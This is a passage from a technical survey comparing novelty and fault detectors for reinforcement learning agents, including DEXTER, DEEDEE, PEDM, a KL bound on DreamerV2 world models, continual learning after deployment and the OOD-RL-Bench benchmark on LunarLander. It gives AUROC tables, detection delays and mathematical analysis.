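The table averages the published AUROC results over the noise strengths and the two kinds of correlation. It includes DEEDEE, a simpler successor to DEXTER, and PEDM, the ensemble of one-step prediction models. OCD and Chan's method are statistical changepoint detectors, which monitor a stream of data for a shift in its distribution. Reacher is a robot arm, and Acrobot is a two-part pendulum that the agent must swing up.

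| Test | DEXTER | DEEDEE | PEDM | OCD | Chan's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0.86 | – | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CartPole, noisy observations | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Acrobot, noisy observations | 0.88 | – | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Reacher, noisy observations | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| CartPole, noisy state | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Reacher, noisy state | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

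PEDM was no better than guessing on pure noise, as expected from the argument about prediction error. With CUSUM added, it raised no alarm within the 200-step limit, while DEXTER+C detected 1-step correlation after 20 steps and 2-step correlation after 28. PEDM did well only on Reacher's noisy observations with 1-step correlation, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.87. With 2-step correlation, which leaves neighbouring errors independent, its AUROC was about 0.50.

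The two changepoint detectors mainly look for a shift in the average, which a change in correlation doesn't cause. On Reacher they usually raised an alarm within the first few steps of an episode, whether or not anything had changed yet. DEXTER also did poorly when 1-step noise affected Reacher's state. Its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.56, and DEXTER+C took almost the full 200 steps to detect the noise.

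### Results on other changes

PEDM was much better than DEXTER at detecting severe physical changes. On CartPole, with the changes designed by Haider and colleagues, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00, and with CUSUM it raised an alarm within 3 steps. DEXTER's AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.71, and DEXTER+C needed at least 50 steps.

For minor changes, DEXTER appeared to do better than PEDM in four of the five CartPole tests, but this result is doubtful. Its AUROC was 0.72 to 0.76 for minor changes, which was higher than for severe ones. Nasvytis and colleagues report either the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, whichever is larger, so a detector whose scores usually fall after a change, with an AUROC of 0.25, appears in their tables with 0.75. Haider and colleagues had found such reversed scores for several detectors on minor CartPole changes. DEXTER+C raised alarms after 42 to 48 steps on average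 for minor changes, but took 50 to 69 steps for four of the severe changes and the full 200 for the fifth. Some of these alarms may have had little to do with the change.

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested both detectors on six tasks. The main faults were random sensor noise, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck motor. They compared each score after a fault with the score at the same step of an undisturbed run. The average AUROCs were close, at 0.917 for PEDM and 0.905 for DEXTER, but PEDM detected faults sooner. With thresholds that produced alarms on about 5 per cent of normal steps, the average detection delay was 12.5 steps for PEDM and 46 for DEXTER.

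None of those four faults was meant to be invisible in single steps. Delaying the observations is a better test of DEXTER's purpose, because a reading from a few steps ago still looks normal. Mittag and colleagues could test this in only two environments. DEXTER+C did better on a simplified version of Breakout, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.54 for PEDM, but PEDM did better on LunarLander, with 0.73 against 0.57. The evidence for DEXTER therefore comes mainly from tests with the autoregressive noise that Nasvytis and colleagues designed it to detect.

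### DEEDEE's two features

DEEDEE keeps DEXTER's ten-step windows and isolation forests but replaces the 794 features with two. One is the average of the ten values. The other measures how similar the latest value $x_{10}$ is to the nine before it:

$$k = s \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{d}{b^2}\right), \qquad d = \sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10} - x_i)^2.$$

If all ten values are equal, $d$ is 0 and $k$ is at its maximum, $s$. As the latest value moves further from the others, $k$ falls toward 0, at a rate controlled by the width $b$. Aljaafari and colleagues set $s$ to 1.5, but its value shouldn't matter, because multiplying a feature by a constant doesn't change where an isolation forest's random cuts fall relative to the data.

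On correlated noise, DEEDEE's AUROC averaged 0.05 higher than DEXTER's for noisy observations and 0.09 higher for noisy states. Most of this gain came from Reacher, and on CartPole the averages differed by only about 0.02. DEXTER was clearly better in some cases, such as the strongest 1-step noise in Reacher's observations, where it scored 0.97 and DEEDEE scored 0.82. The researchers tuned $b$ on 100 extra episodes, which gave DEEDEE an advantage over DEXTER if those episodes contained disturbances.

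The researchers also tested each feature separately. For noisy observations, the similarity feature alone averaged 0.82 and the window average 0.78, compared with 0.86 for both together and 0.81 for DEXTER. So a single well-chosen feature can roughly match DEXTER's 794 features on these tests.

DEEDEE's results on physical changes are harder to interpret. On Reacher, its AUROC was the same to two decimal places for the minor and severe versions of four of the five changes. A detector that responds to the change should do better when the change is larger. The scores may instead reflect ordinary differences between early and late steps, because the normal steps in these tests came before the change and the novel ones after it. PEDM detected four of the five severe changes with an AUROC of at least 0.95, while DEEDEE never exceeded 0.72.

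DEEDEE's speed advantage is much clearer. It trained on 45 episodes of 100 steps in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. DEXTER is also slow in use. Mittag and colleagues measured between 4 and 117 milliseconds per step, depending on the task, with a median of 18. A robot controller that acts 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each step. Mittag and colleagues' own detector, based on simple window statistics, took about 0.014 milliseconds, and its average AUROC of 0.898 was close to DEXTER's.

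### Why two features can be enough

Neither of DEEDEE's features measures correlation directly, and Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why it detects correlated noise. The arithmetic of short windows explains much of this. The table gives exact values for ten-step windows and noise with a variance of 1.

| Noise | Variance of the change between neighbours | Variance of the window average | Average $d$ |
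|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.0 | 0.10 | 18.0 |
| 1-step, $\phi = 0.9$ | 0.2 | 0.73 | 7.0 |
| 2-step, $\phi = 0.9$ | 2.0 | 0.43 | 11.8 |

Correlated errors tend to stay on one side of zero for a while, so the window average strays further from zero. The values within the window also lie closer together, which lowers $d$. Both features therefore change, even for 2-step noise, where the changes between neighbouring values are no different from those in white noise.

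DEXTER's larger set of features may make it worse at detecting faults. Ten numbers can't contain 794 independent pieces of information, so many of the features must overlap or be irrelevant to a particular fault. An isolation forest picks the feature for each cut at random. If only 8 of the 794 respond to a fault, about 1 per cent of cuts use one of them, and a path of eight cuts has less than an 8 per cent chance of including one. *PIDForest* (Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder, 2019) presents a variant that chooses its cuts deliberately, partly to avoid wasting them on irrelevant features. However, *Isolation-based anomaly detection* reports that the original method works well even with many irrelevant features. Nobody has tested whether irrelevant features explain DEXTER's results.

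DEEDEE is likely to miss a fault that changes the pattern within a window but not its average or spread. For example, if a motor's normal vibration repeats every five steps and a fault doubles its frequency without making it stronger, the readings pass through the same five values in a different order. Every ten-step window still contains each value twice, so both of DEEDEE's features keep the same distribution. But the correlation between neighbouring readings drops from 0.31 to −0.81, and DEXTER's features would reflect that change.

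Both detectors can also miss a fault in the relationship between dimensions, because they score each dimension separately. If a robot's speed reading no longer matches the change in its position, each series may look normal by itself. Neither detector takes the agent's action into account, so a motor that responds wrongly to a command may also look normal. Averaging over dimensions also dilutes a fault in a single sensor. If one of 45 sensors fails and its score rises by 0.3, the overall score rises by less than 0.01. Since PEDM uses the action and reacts quickly to large changes, Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining it with DEXTER.

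### Longer windows and later alarms

A longer window makes small changes easier to detect, but it delays alarms because it contains more data from before the change. Suppose normal scores are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and a detector averages the last $W$ of them. To keep false alarms to 1 per cent of normal windows, the threshold must be $2.33/\sqrt{W}$ above the normal mean. If a change raises every score by $\delta$, then after $j$ steps the window's average has risen by $j\delta/W$. It is expected to reach the threshold when

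$$j = \frac{2.33\sqrt{W}}{\delta},$$

provided that $j$ is no larger than $W$. The table shows the number of steps this takes.

| Window | Scores rise by 3 | Scores rise by 1 | Scores rise by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | Not reached | Not reached |
| 10 steps | 3 | 8 | Not reached |
| 100 steps | 8 | 24 | 47 |

The best window therefore depends on the change, which the designer doesn't know in advance. The same problem arises in monitoring other deployed systems. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) describes a window that spans a change as a mixture of the old and new distributions, weighted by how much of the window comes from each. In experiments with an image classifier, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) found that short windows worked better for abrupt changes and long ones for gradual changes.

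Mittag and colleagues measured the trade-off for their own one-step detector. Averaging its scores over 20 steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969, but also raised the average delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Nasvytis and colleagues chose a ten-step window for DEXTER as a compromise and suggest that future versions use several window lengths at once.

Weak correlations take a long time to detect, whatever window the designer chooses. Suppose a detector knows which correlation to expect and multiplies the odds from each step. The logarithm of those odds grows on average by $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\phi^2)$ per step. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a change then takes about 8 steps if the correlation is 0.9, and about 48 if it is 0.5. A detector that has to allow for many kinds of disturbance will usually need longer.

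## Detecting change with the agent's own world model

Developers train RIQN, PEDM and DEXTER separately from the agent. Some agents already have a predictor, because they learn a world model and train their policy mostly on sequences that this model generates. The predictions usually have no use after training. But the world model learned from the same experience as the policy, so when its predictions fail, the policy may be in unfamiliar conditions too.

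Zollicoffer and colleagues apply this idea to DreamerV2, an agent from *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020). Their detector compares what the world model predicted with what the agent then saw, and they say it requires no threshold tuning.

### Estimates before and after the image

At each step, DreamerV2 receives an image $x_t$. It summarises the current situation in $z_t$, a set of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, and uses the history $h_t$ to summarise everything that came before. One network calculates $h_t$ from the previous history, situation and action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.

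The model estimates the current situation twice. The first estimate, the prior $p(z_t \mid h_t)$, uses only the history. The second, the posterior $p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$, also uses the new image. In the locked-door room, just after the agent turns the yellow key, the prior gives a high probability to an open door before the new image arrives.

Other networks turn the summary back into an image and predict the reward. Training improves these outputs and also shrinks the gap between the two estimates, which it measures with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$, this is

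$$\mathrm{KL}[P \,\|\, Q] = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 90 per cent to a door being open after it receives the image. If the prior probability was 50 per cent, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or 0.37. If it was 10 per cent, the divergence is 1.76. The divergence is never negative, and it is 0 when the two distributions are identical. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the first example gives 0.51 instead of 0.37, and the divergence from one distribution to another can be larger than the sum of the divergences from the first to a third and from the third to the second.

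Bayesian surprise is the divergence of the posterior from the prior. DreamerV2's training reduces this divergence mainly by moving the prior towards the posterior, because moving the posterior towards a prior that predicts poorly would make the posterior less informative. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, this "KL balancing" substantially improved performance in many games.

### The KL bound

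The obvious detector would raise an alarm when surprise exceeds a fixed threshold, but normal surprise differs between environments. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead compare it with a quantity that they calculate afresh at each step. They run the model again with an empty history, $h_0$, in place of the real one. This produces an estimate from the image alone, $p(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)$, and one from no information at all, $p(z_t \mid h_0)$. A step counts as normal if

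$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{KL}[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)] \le\; &\mathrm{KL}[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_0)]\\ &- \mathrm{KL}[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)].\end{aligned}$$

The left side is the surprise. The first term on the right measures how far the full estimate is from one made with no information, and the second how far it is from one made from the image alone. Their difference is therefore the improvement that the image alone brings:

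$$\sum_{z} p(z \mid h_t, x_t)\,\ln\frac{p(z \mid h_0, x_t)}{p(z \mid h_0)}.$$

In familiar conditions, the history predicts the situation well, so the left side is small. The image alone also identifies the situation fairly well, so the right side is large.

The table shows three steps with invented numbers. It replaces the 32 variables with one that has four values: door open, door shut, and two unrelated scenes. In the second column, someone has changed the lock. In the third, a fault has scrambled the image.

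| | Normal step | Changed lock | Scrambled image |
|---|---|---|---|
| From history alone | 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 |
| From image alone | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.88, 0.04 |
| From both | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.80, 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 |
| From neither | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 0.25 each |
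| Surprise (left side) | 0.04 | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| First term on the right | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.68 |
| Second term on the right | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2.20 |
| Right side | 1.14 | 1.14 | −1.52 |
| Alarm | No | Yes | Yes |

With the changed lock, the image is clear but contradicts the history, and the surprise exceeds the right side. With the scrambled image, the model mostly relies on its history, so the surprise is hardly higher than on the normal step, and a threshold on surprise alone could easily miss the change. But the image alone suggests the wrong scene, which is worse than no information, so the right side is negative. Since surprise can't be negative, the detector always raises an alarm in this case.

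### Whether the bound removes the threshold

The bound has no number for an operator to set, and the same rule was used in every environment. Zollicoffer and colleagues also built a simpler detector, PP-Mare, which turns the prior and posterior into images and compares their pixels. PP-Mare needs a threshold, and the best value ranged from 0.5 in some Atari games to 7 for a walking robot.

Their objection to thresholds, that choosing one requires some idea of which novelties will occur, applies to thresholds tuned on examples of novelty. But Nasvytis and colleagues set theirs from normal episodes alone, and one could set a threshold on surprise the same way. The experiments don't compare the bound with such a threshold, so they don't show how much the right side of the bound adds.

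The bound also has a built-in threshold. Rearranged, the rule is to raise an alarm if surprise minus the image's contribution is above 0. Replacing 0 with 0.5, or doubling the image's contribution, would give a detector with fewer or more alarms. The theory doesn't show that 0 produces any particular false positive rate. It assumes a perfectly trained model that is never surprised, so the bound holds whenever the image alone is at least as good as no information. Real models don't meet this assumption. The researchers also acknowledge that the bound can fail without any novelty because KL divergence isn't a true distance, and they call it a useful approximation rather than a strict guarantee.

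Some of the tuning now happens during training, because a developer has to judge when the world model is good enough. Early in training on MiniGrid, the surprise exceeded the right side of the inequality, and the detector treated everything as novel. It accepted normal steps only once the model had learned to predict from its history. An operator who finds the detector too sensitive has no setting to change.

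### Results in MiniGrid, Atari and DeepMind Control

For each test, the researchers trained an agent in the normal environment, froze it and recorded 300 episodes in a changed version. They used a small MiniGrid room with a key and a door, four Atari games, and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control suite, which the agents saw as images. RIQN learned from a million normal transitions, and the researchers tuned its settings for each environment.

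The bound's false positive rate was at most 1 per cent in every environment. RIQN's was 52 per cent in MiniGrid, between 17 and 43 per cent in the Atari games, and 27.5 per cent on average in DeepMind Control. Danesh and Fern had already called much lower rates too high for practical use, so RIQN is a weak baseline here.

The table gives a selection of results, including some of the weakest. Delays are in steps.

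| Environment and change | Bound, delay | Bound, AUROC | RIQN, delay | RIQN, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: random teleporting | at most 0.01 | 0.99 | 6.3 | 0.95 |
| MiniGrid: lava around the goal | 0.1 | 0.73 | at most 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys | 1.0 | at least 0.99 | 93.1 | 0.71 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 52.6 | 0.71 | 347.5 | 0.51 |
| Seaquest: stronger gravity | 45.8 | 0.95 | 157.3 | 0.39 |
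| Walker: much longer thighs | at most 0.01 | at least 0.99 | 7.8 | 0.72 |
| Walker: weak image noise | 17.6 | 0.57 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Cart and pole: weak image noise | 24.1 | 0.85 | 3.7 | at least 0.99 |
| Quadruped: joint damping | 89.8 | 0.51 | 94.3 | 0.43 |
| Quadruped: stronger joint damping | 112.9 | 0.51 | 103.0 | 0.49 |

The bound worked best on changes that were obvious in a single image or movement. In Kangaroo, it took about one step to detect that the monkeys were missing, a change that had reduced some Atari agents' scores to zero. It was slower when the change affected movement only gradually, as in Seaquest. RIQN was better at detecting weak noise.

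With increased damping in the quadruped's joints, the bound's AUROC of 0.51 was hardly better than guessing. A detector that raised an alarm at random on 1 per cent of steps would take 100 steps on average, close to the bound's delays of 90 and 113 steps. RIQN and PP-Mare had AUROCs below 0.5, so the problem isn't specific to the bound. Damping probably changes each image so little that a prediction one step ahead stays about as accurate. Adding up small errors with CUSUM might help, but that would bring back a slack and a threshold. The results don't include the agents' rewards, so it's unclear whether missing this change would have mattered.

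The AUROC figures measure only how well surprise, the left side of the bound, separates novel steps from normal ones, while the delays and false positive rates test the complete rule. In Seaquest with stronger gravity, the AUROC was 0.95, but the alarm took 46 steps on average. PP-Mare had a lower AUROC, 0.88, but its tuned threshold produced an alarm after 24 steps. The bound's fixed rule may therefore have been too cautious here.

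The bound ran about 500 times faster than RIQN on Atari and 1,300 times faster on DeepMind Control, because RIQN makes separate predictions for every part of the observation. The bound is harder to use with other kinds of world model. The researchers adapted it to IRIS, which predicts with a transformer, and tested it on three changes to Freeway. Its AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.88, compared with at least 0.98 for DreamerV2. Some diffusion-based models generate the next image directly and have no prior and posterior to compare, so the researchers used PP-Mare for those.

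They also checked whether the policy became less certain when surprise rose. It hardly did at any stage of training, so a policy's strong preference for one action is little evidence that conditions are normal.

### Flagging what the policy never visited

A world model learns from experience the policy collects, and the policy visits fewer places as it improves. The detector can therefore flag a change in the world when there is only a gap in the agent's experience. The FakeGoal experiment shows how serious this can be. The researchers disabled the goal in the MiniGrid room and counted a transition as novel only if the agent interacted with this fake goal.

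| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| KL bound | 0.49 |
| PP-Mare | 0.46 |
| RIQN | 0.21 |
| KL bound, agent trained from both sides | 0.91 |

The bound often raised a false alarm at the door, which worked normally, because the agent had never seen the far side in training. When the researchers trained an agent from both sides of the room, the door no longer set off the alarm and accuracy rose to 0.91.

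The original alarms at the door were reasonable if they were meant to stop an agent in an unfamiliar situation, because the policy had no training there either. They were false alarms if they were meant to signal that the rules had changed and somebody should repair the model.

Wider exploration helps, but the researchers knew which part of the room the agent had missed. A developer usually doesn't know what an agent has missed, and can't let an expensive robot try everything. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) tests a partial remedy. The agent learns from recorded data and collects additional data itself when a measure of unfamiliarity passes a threshold. Performance varied little for thresholds between 1.2 and 2.0, although training was less stable at 2.0.

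### Ignoring faulty sensors and avoiding unfamiliar plans

Surprise can trigger an alarm that stops the agent, but it can also help the agent keep working. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025), a driving agent based on DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, had several sensors and could ignore those that seemed faulty. At each step, it looked for a set of sensors that produced little surprise. To prepare the agent to drive without some sensors, the researchers hid random ones during training. In simulated driving with up to five faulty sensors and at least one working sensor, this agent generally kept more of its reward than the alternatives.

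Choosing the least surprising sensors makes sense when the sensors are at fault, but it could do harm after a dynamics novelty. If someone changes the lock in the grid room, the camera that shows the door still shut produces the most surprise, so the agent would ignore the evidence it most needs.

For agents with a single camera, Zollicoffer and colleagues use a different test. The model reconstructs the image without using its history, and if the error is more than five standard deviations above the normal average, the agent ignores the image and acts on the model's prediction. This test would accept a clear picture of a shut door, since it checks only whether the image looks normal. The group also returns to using a threshold, although this one needs only normal data.

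Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, use novelty scores before the agent acts. A planner imagines many sequences of actions and picks one that ends close to the goal. The researchers add a penalty for each imagined state that a separate network, trained on the same data as the world model, reconstructs badly:

$$L = L_{\text{goal}} + w\sum_i L_{\text{novelty}}(z_i).$$

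This penalty discourages plans that depend on predictions far from the training data. On three tasks in which a simulated robot moved small particles, a rope or a cloth, the remaining distance to the goal fell by 7, 27 and 42 per cent. However, each result is an average over only five scenes and uses the weight $w$ that worked best for that task. With a weight of 0.125, which was best for the rope, the robot did worse on the particle task than with no penalty.

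### Resuming training after an alarm

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, proposed using DreamerV3's prediction errors to trigger an emergency stop. Their detector predicts the next 16 steps and compares its predictions with what happens. In simulation, the errors rose clearly when gravity increased by half for a walking figure and when a robot arm's elbow began to turn three times as far. On a real quadcopter, they peaked when somebody hit it with a broomstick. Other changes were indistinguishable from noise when the researchers averaged the errors over all measurements, but often showed up in individual measurements.

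A year later, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) used the alarm to restart training instead of stopping the robot. The program tracks its errors in predicting observations and rewards. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, DreamerV3 resumes its usual training, using only experience from after the change. Training stops again when the prediction errors, the reward and several internal measures of learning have settled.

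| Robot | Change | Further training before behaviour recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-legged walker | One joint's gear ratio halved | Under 10,000 steps (2 minutes) |
| Simulated four-legged ANYmal | Three leg motors limited to a third of their speed | About 5,000 steps (4 minutes) |
| Real model car, one tenth of full size | Move from the simulator to the real track | About 10,000 steps (8 minutes) to drive stably, 40,000 to reach its simulated reward |
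| The same car | Socks on the rear wheels | About 10,000 steps |

These times are short compared with the original training, which took 25 million steps for ANYmal and 10 million for the car. Recovery wasn't always complete. The walker still tripped occasionally, and the car with socks learned to drive more slowly. One ANYmal run never settled, so training was eventually abandoned.

The socks also exposed a weakness in detection, because they cut the car's reward by about a fifth but hardly raised the average error in its predicted observations. The error in its predicted turning speed did peak, but averaging over all measurements hid that peak. With ANYmal, the program recognised the fault from the drop in reward, whereas Zollicoffer and colleagues wanted to avoid waiting for reward to fall.

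Domberg and Schildbach don't report a false positive rate. If the errors were independent and Gaussian, one normal step in 370 would lie beyond three standard deviations, which is about one false alarm every 18 seconds for a car that makes 20 decisions a second. This is a rough estimate because the real errors overlap in time. Each false alarm would restart learning in a robot that had been working properly. The detector can also miss a slow change, because the recent average can rise along with it.

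The robot also has to make mistakes in order to learn from them. After the car moved to the real track, it often came too close to the walls and crashed. Crashes matter little with a model car in a laboratory, but the researchers say that such unpredictable behaviour usually rules the method out for real systems, and they suggest adding a conventional controller that blocks dangerous actions. They add that the right time to stop learning depends on the situation. A factory robot with a damaged joint may only need to reach a safe place, whereas a rover on another planet has to keep adapting.

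### Repairing learned rules

A neural world model stores its knowledge across millions of weights, so correcting one fact can take many examples. Jonathan Balloch's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, describes an agent called WorldCloner that instead learns explicit rules from experience. Each rule links a condition and an action to an effect, as in "if the agent faces the locked door holding the yellow key and uses the key, the door unlocks".

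The conditions are ranges of values. If a known effect occurs in a new place, WorldCloner widens the range to include that place. If the same action has a different effect there, it splits the old rule and adds a new one. Either repair needs only one observation. After training, the agent freezes its rules. It raises an alarm when one rule fails twice in a row, or when predictions fail on consecutive visits to the same state. After an alarm, it resumes learning and trains its policy on a mix of 60 per cent real and 40 per cent imagined experience.

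The thesis compares WorldCloner with PPO and DreamerV2, which had no detector and kept learning throughout. The table shows how many real steps each agent needed after the change to come within 5 per cent of its final performance, averaged over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
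| Lava becomes harmful | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner can repair its rule about the key after one failed attempt, but its policy still took almost a million steps to recover. Correcting the world model is only a small part of adapting, because the agent also has to find the blue key, learn that it works, and then change its choices all along the route. DreamerV2 adapted to the new key in fewer real steps, but it needed 382 million policy updates, compared with WorldCloner's 1.6 million.

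DreamerV2 never learned that the lava had become harmless, even after another 2.5 million steps. Its world model continued to predict harm, so its policy kept to the long route and never collected the evidence that would have corrected the model. As in FakeGoal, the policy's actions determined what the world model could learn. WorldCloner and PPO found the shortcut because their actions still varied a little, but they took more than 25,000 steps to react.

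The comparison favours WorldCloner partly because its rule learner receives the type, colour and position of every object. These grid worlds also involve almost no randomness. On an icy floor where one step in five fails, two failures in a row would be common, so an alarm triggered by two failures would often be false unless the rules allowed for slips.

### Learning without waiting for an alarm

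Behdin and colleagues argue for continual learning, without waiting for an alarm, in what they call measurable deployment, where the environment is too complex for the agent to master but a trustworthy reward remains available. An agent that can reach the best possible policy has no need to keep learning. Their example is a checkers program whose developers have solved the game. In measurable deployment, the agent always has room to improve and can use the reward to do so.

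Conditions also keep changing after deployment. The agent's own actions can alter its environment, as when recommendations change what users like. Outside forces such as wear and the seasons alter it too. The designers may change the goal, and situations will arise that no finite training period could have included.

Two commercial systems improved through continual learning. The code-completion system showed 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The ride-sharing system brought in over $30 million in extra revenue a year. We can infer little from these figures about robots that can injure someone.

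The researchers also simulated a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. An agent had to swing it upright and keep it there for 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, they froze a copy of the agent's policy and tested how well it did without further learning. With a clean joint, the later copies did as well as the learning agent. As the joint rusted, the copies no longer pushed hard enough, while the learning agent adapted. The same trend appeared across 30 runs. Continuous learning suits a slow change like this, which a detector that compares each error with a recent average has difficulty catching. The task is also forgiving, since the agent receives a reward at every step and dropping the pendulum does no damage.

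The main objection to letting an agent keep learning after deployment is safety. Developers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before they deploy it and record where it fails, but an agent that keeps learning may no longer follow the policy they tested. Behdin and colleagues reply that tests of a fixed policy also become unreliable when the world changes, and the policy then either degrades or needs human intervention. They recommend continuously monitoring the agent's performance and safety, and keeping a fallback policy ready in case the agent behaves unexpectedly.

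This reply shows that freezing a policy doesn't make it safe, but it doesn't show that continued learning is safer. An operator can stop a frozen agent when conditions change, whereas a learning agent has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict. Which is safer depends largely on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the agent can practise somewhere harmless first. It also depends on the reward, because a failing sensor could report success when the agent is doing badly, and continual learning would then reinforce the bad behaviour. Behdin and colleagues accept this limit and restrict their argument to rewards that can be trusted. Their fallback policy also needs a detector to determine when it should take over.

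## Eight detectors compared on the same faults

A fallback policy needs a detector that works on whatever fault occurs, but in most of the tests so far, researchers chose the faults for their own detector. Mittag and colleagues built OOD-RL-Bench to compare detectors on a common set of faults, and first tried it on LunarLander. Their agent, a version of DQN, averaged a return of about 230, which counts as solving the task. At each step, the agent receives eight numbers: the lander's position, velocity, tilt and rate of turn, and whether each leg touches the ground. It then fires one of three engines or none.

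Eight detectors learned from the same 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps. The researchers then tested them on 20 flights for each of nine faults. Every fault began at step 166 and lasted until the flight ended. The table gives averages over the nine faults. The last column shows the share of normal steps a detector would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 95 per cent of the faulty ones.

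| Detector | What raises its score | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Movement that differs from the predictions | 0.874 | 38% |
| Time-series features | Unusual statistics in a window of recent steps | 0.839 | 38% |
| Kernel density | A state that was rare in normal flights | 0.730 | 61% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Differences between several models' predictions | 0.720 | 64% |
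| Autoencoder | A state that a network compresses and restores badly | 0.705 | 67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average normal state | 0.649 | 74% |
| Lyapunov divergence | Fast separation from the most similar normal flight | 0.539 | 74% |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation from a normal average | 0.495 | 81% |

CUSUM did no better than guessing, although it is designed to detect lasting changes. This version probably added up deviations in the readings themselves, as CUSUM does in a November 2026 follow-up by Mittag and colleagues, whereas Danesh and Fern applied it to prediction errors. That may explain the poor result, since a lander's height and speed change throughout a normal flight and these deviations build up even without a fault.

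### Live faults and edited recordings

The researchers edited five of the faults into recordings of normal flights. The other four acted on the simulator while the agent was flying. The delay in the table is the average number of steps before the best detector's alarm, with a maximum of 334.

| Fault | How applied | Best detector | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on all readings | Edited | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
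| Readings drop to zero at random | Edited | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Edited | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Readings shift and spread out | Edited | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Readings arrive up to 10 steps late | Edited | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Engine command sticks | Live | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Every movement is scaled up | Live | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
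| Movement is scaled up only when the main engine fires | Live | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Scaling grows over 200 steps | Live | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

Editing a recording gives every detector identical data, but it doesn't show how the agent would react to the fault. If a real sensor reported the lander's tilt ten steps late, the agent would correct the tilt too late and might swing from side to side or crash. In an edited recording, the agent flew normally using the correct readings and only the detector receives the late ones, so the data lacks the unusual flying that might have made the fault easier to detect.

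Editing the recorded command would not simulate a stuck engine, because the lander's motion would stay the same. Mittag and colleagues therefore made the simulator repeat an earlier command and let the agent respond. Kernel density detected this fault best, although it has no information about the engines. The fault soon took the lander into states rare in normal flights, so an alarm would warn the operator without identifying the engine as the cause.

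### Why some faults are almost solved

In a normal flight, position and speed change smoothly. Random noise makes the readings jump at every step, so even simple statistics computed over a short window change immediately. Shuffling has a similar effect because each value, though normal, no longer fits its neighbours. Dropout is also easy to detect. At half its maximum severity, each reading has a 40 per cent chance of becoming zero at any given step, so the chance that at least one of the six readings for position, velocity and rotation becomes zero is $1 - 0.6^6$, or about 95 per cent.

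Delayed readings still look normal, and so do the changes between them, but the lander's movement in those readings no longer matches the agent's commands. PEDM compares the two, but it finds a mismatch only when the agent's recent commands vary. If the agent has fired no engine for 20 steps, a ten-step delay is almost undetectable by this comparison.

The fault that depends on the main engine directly affects only the steps on which that engine fires. Suppose a detector separates those steps perfectly and can only guess on the rest. If they make up a share $f$ of the steps after the fault begins, its AUROC is

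$$f \times 1 + (1-f) \times 0.5 = 0.5 + \frac{f}{2}.$$

A score of 0.636 could therefore come from perfect detection on 27 per cent of steps. Such a detector would be useful despite its low AUROC, because one alarm would be enough. But PEDM's average delay was the full 334 steps, so it gave no useful warning in any of the 20 flights.

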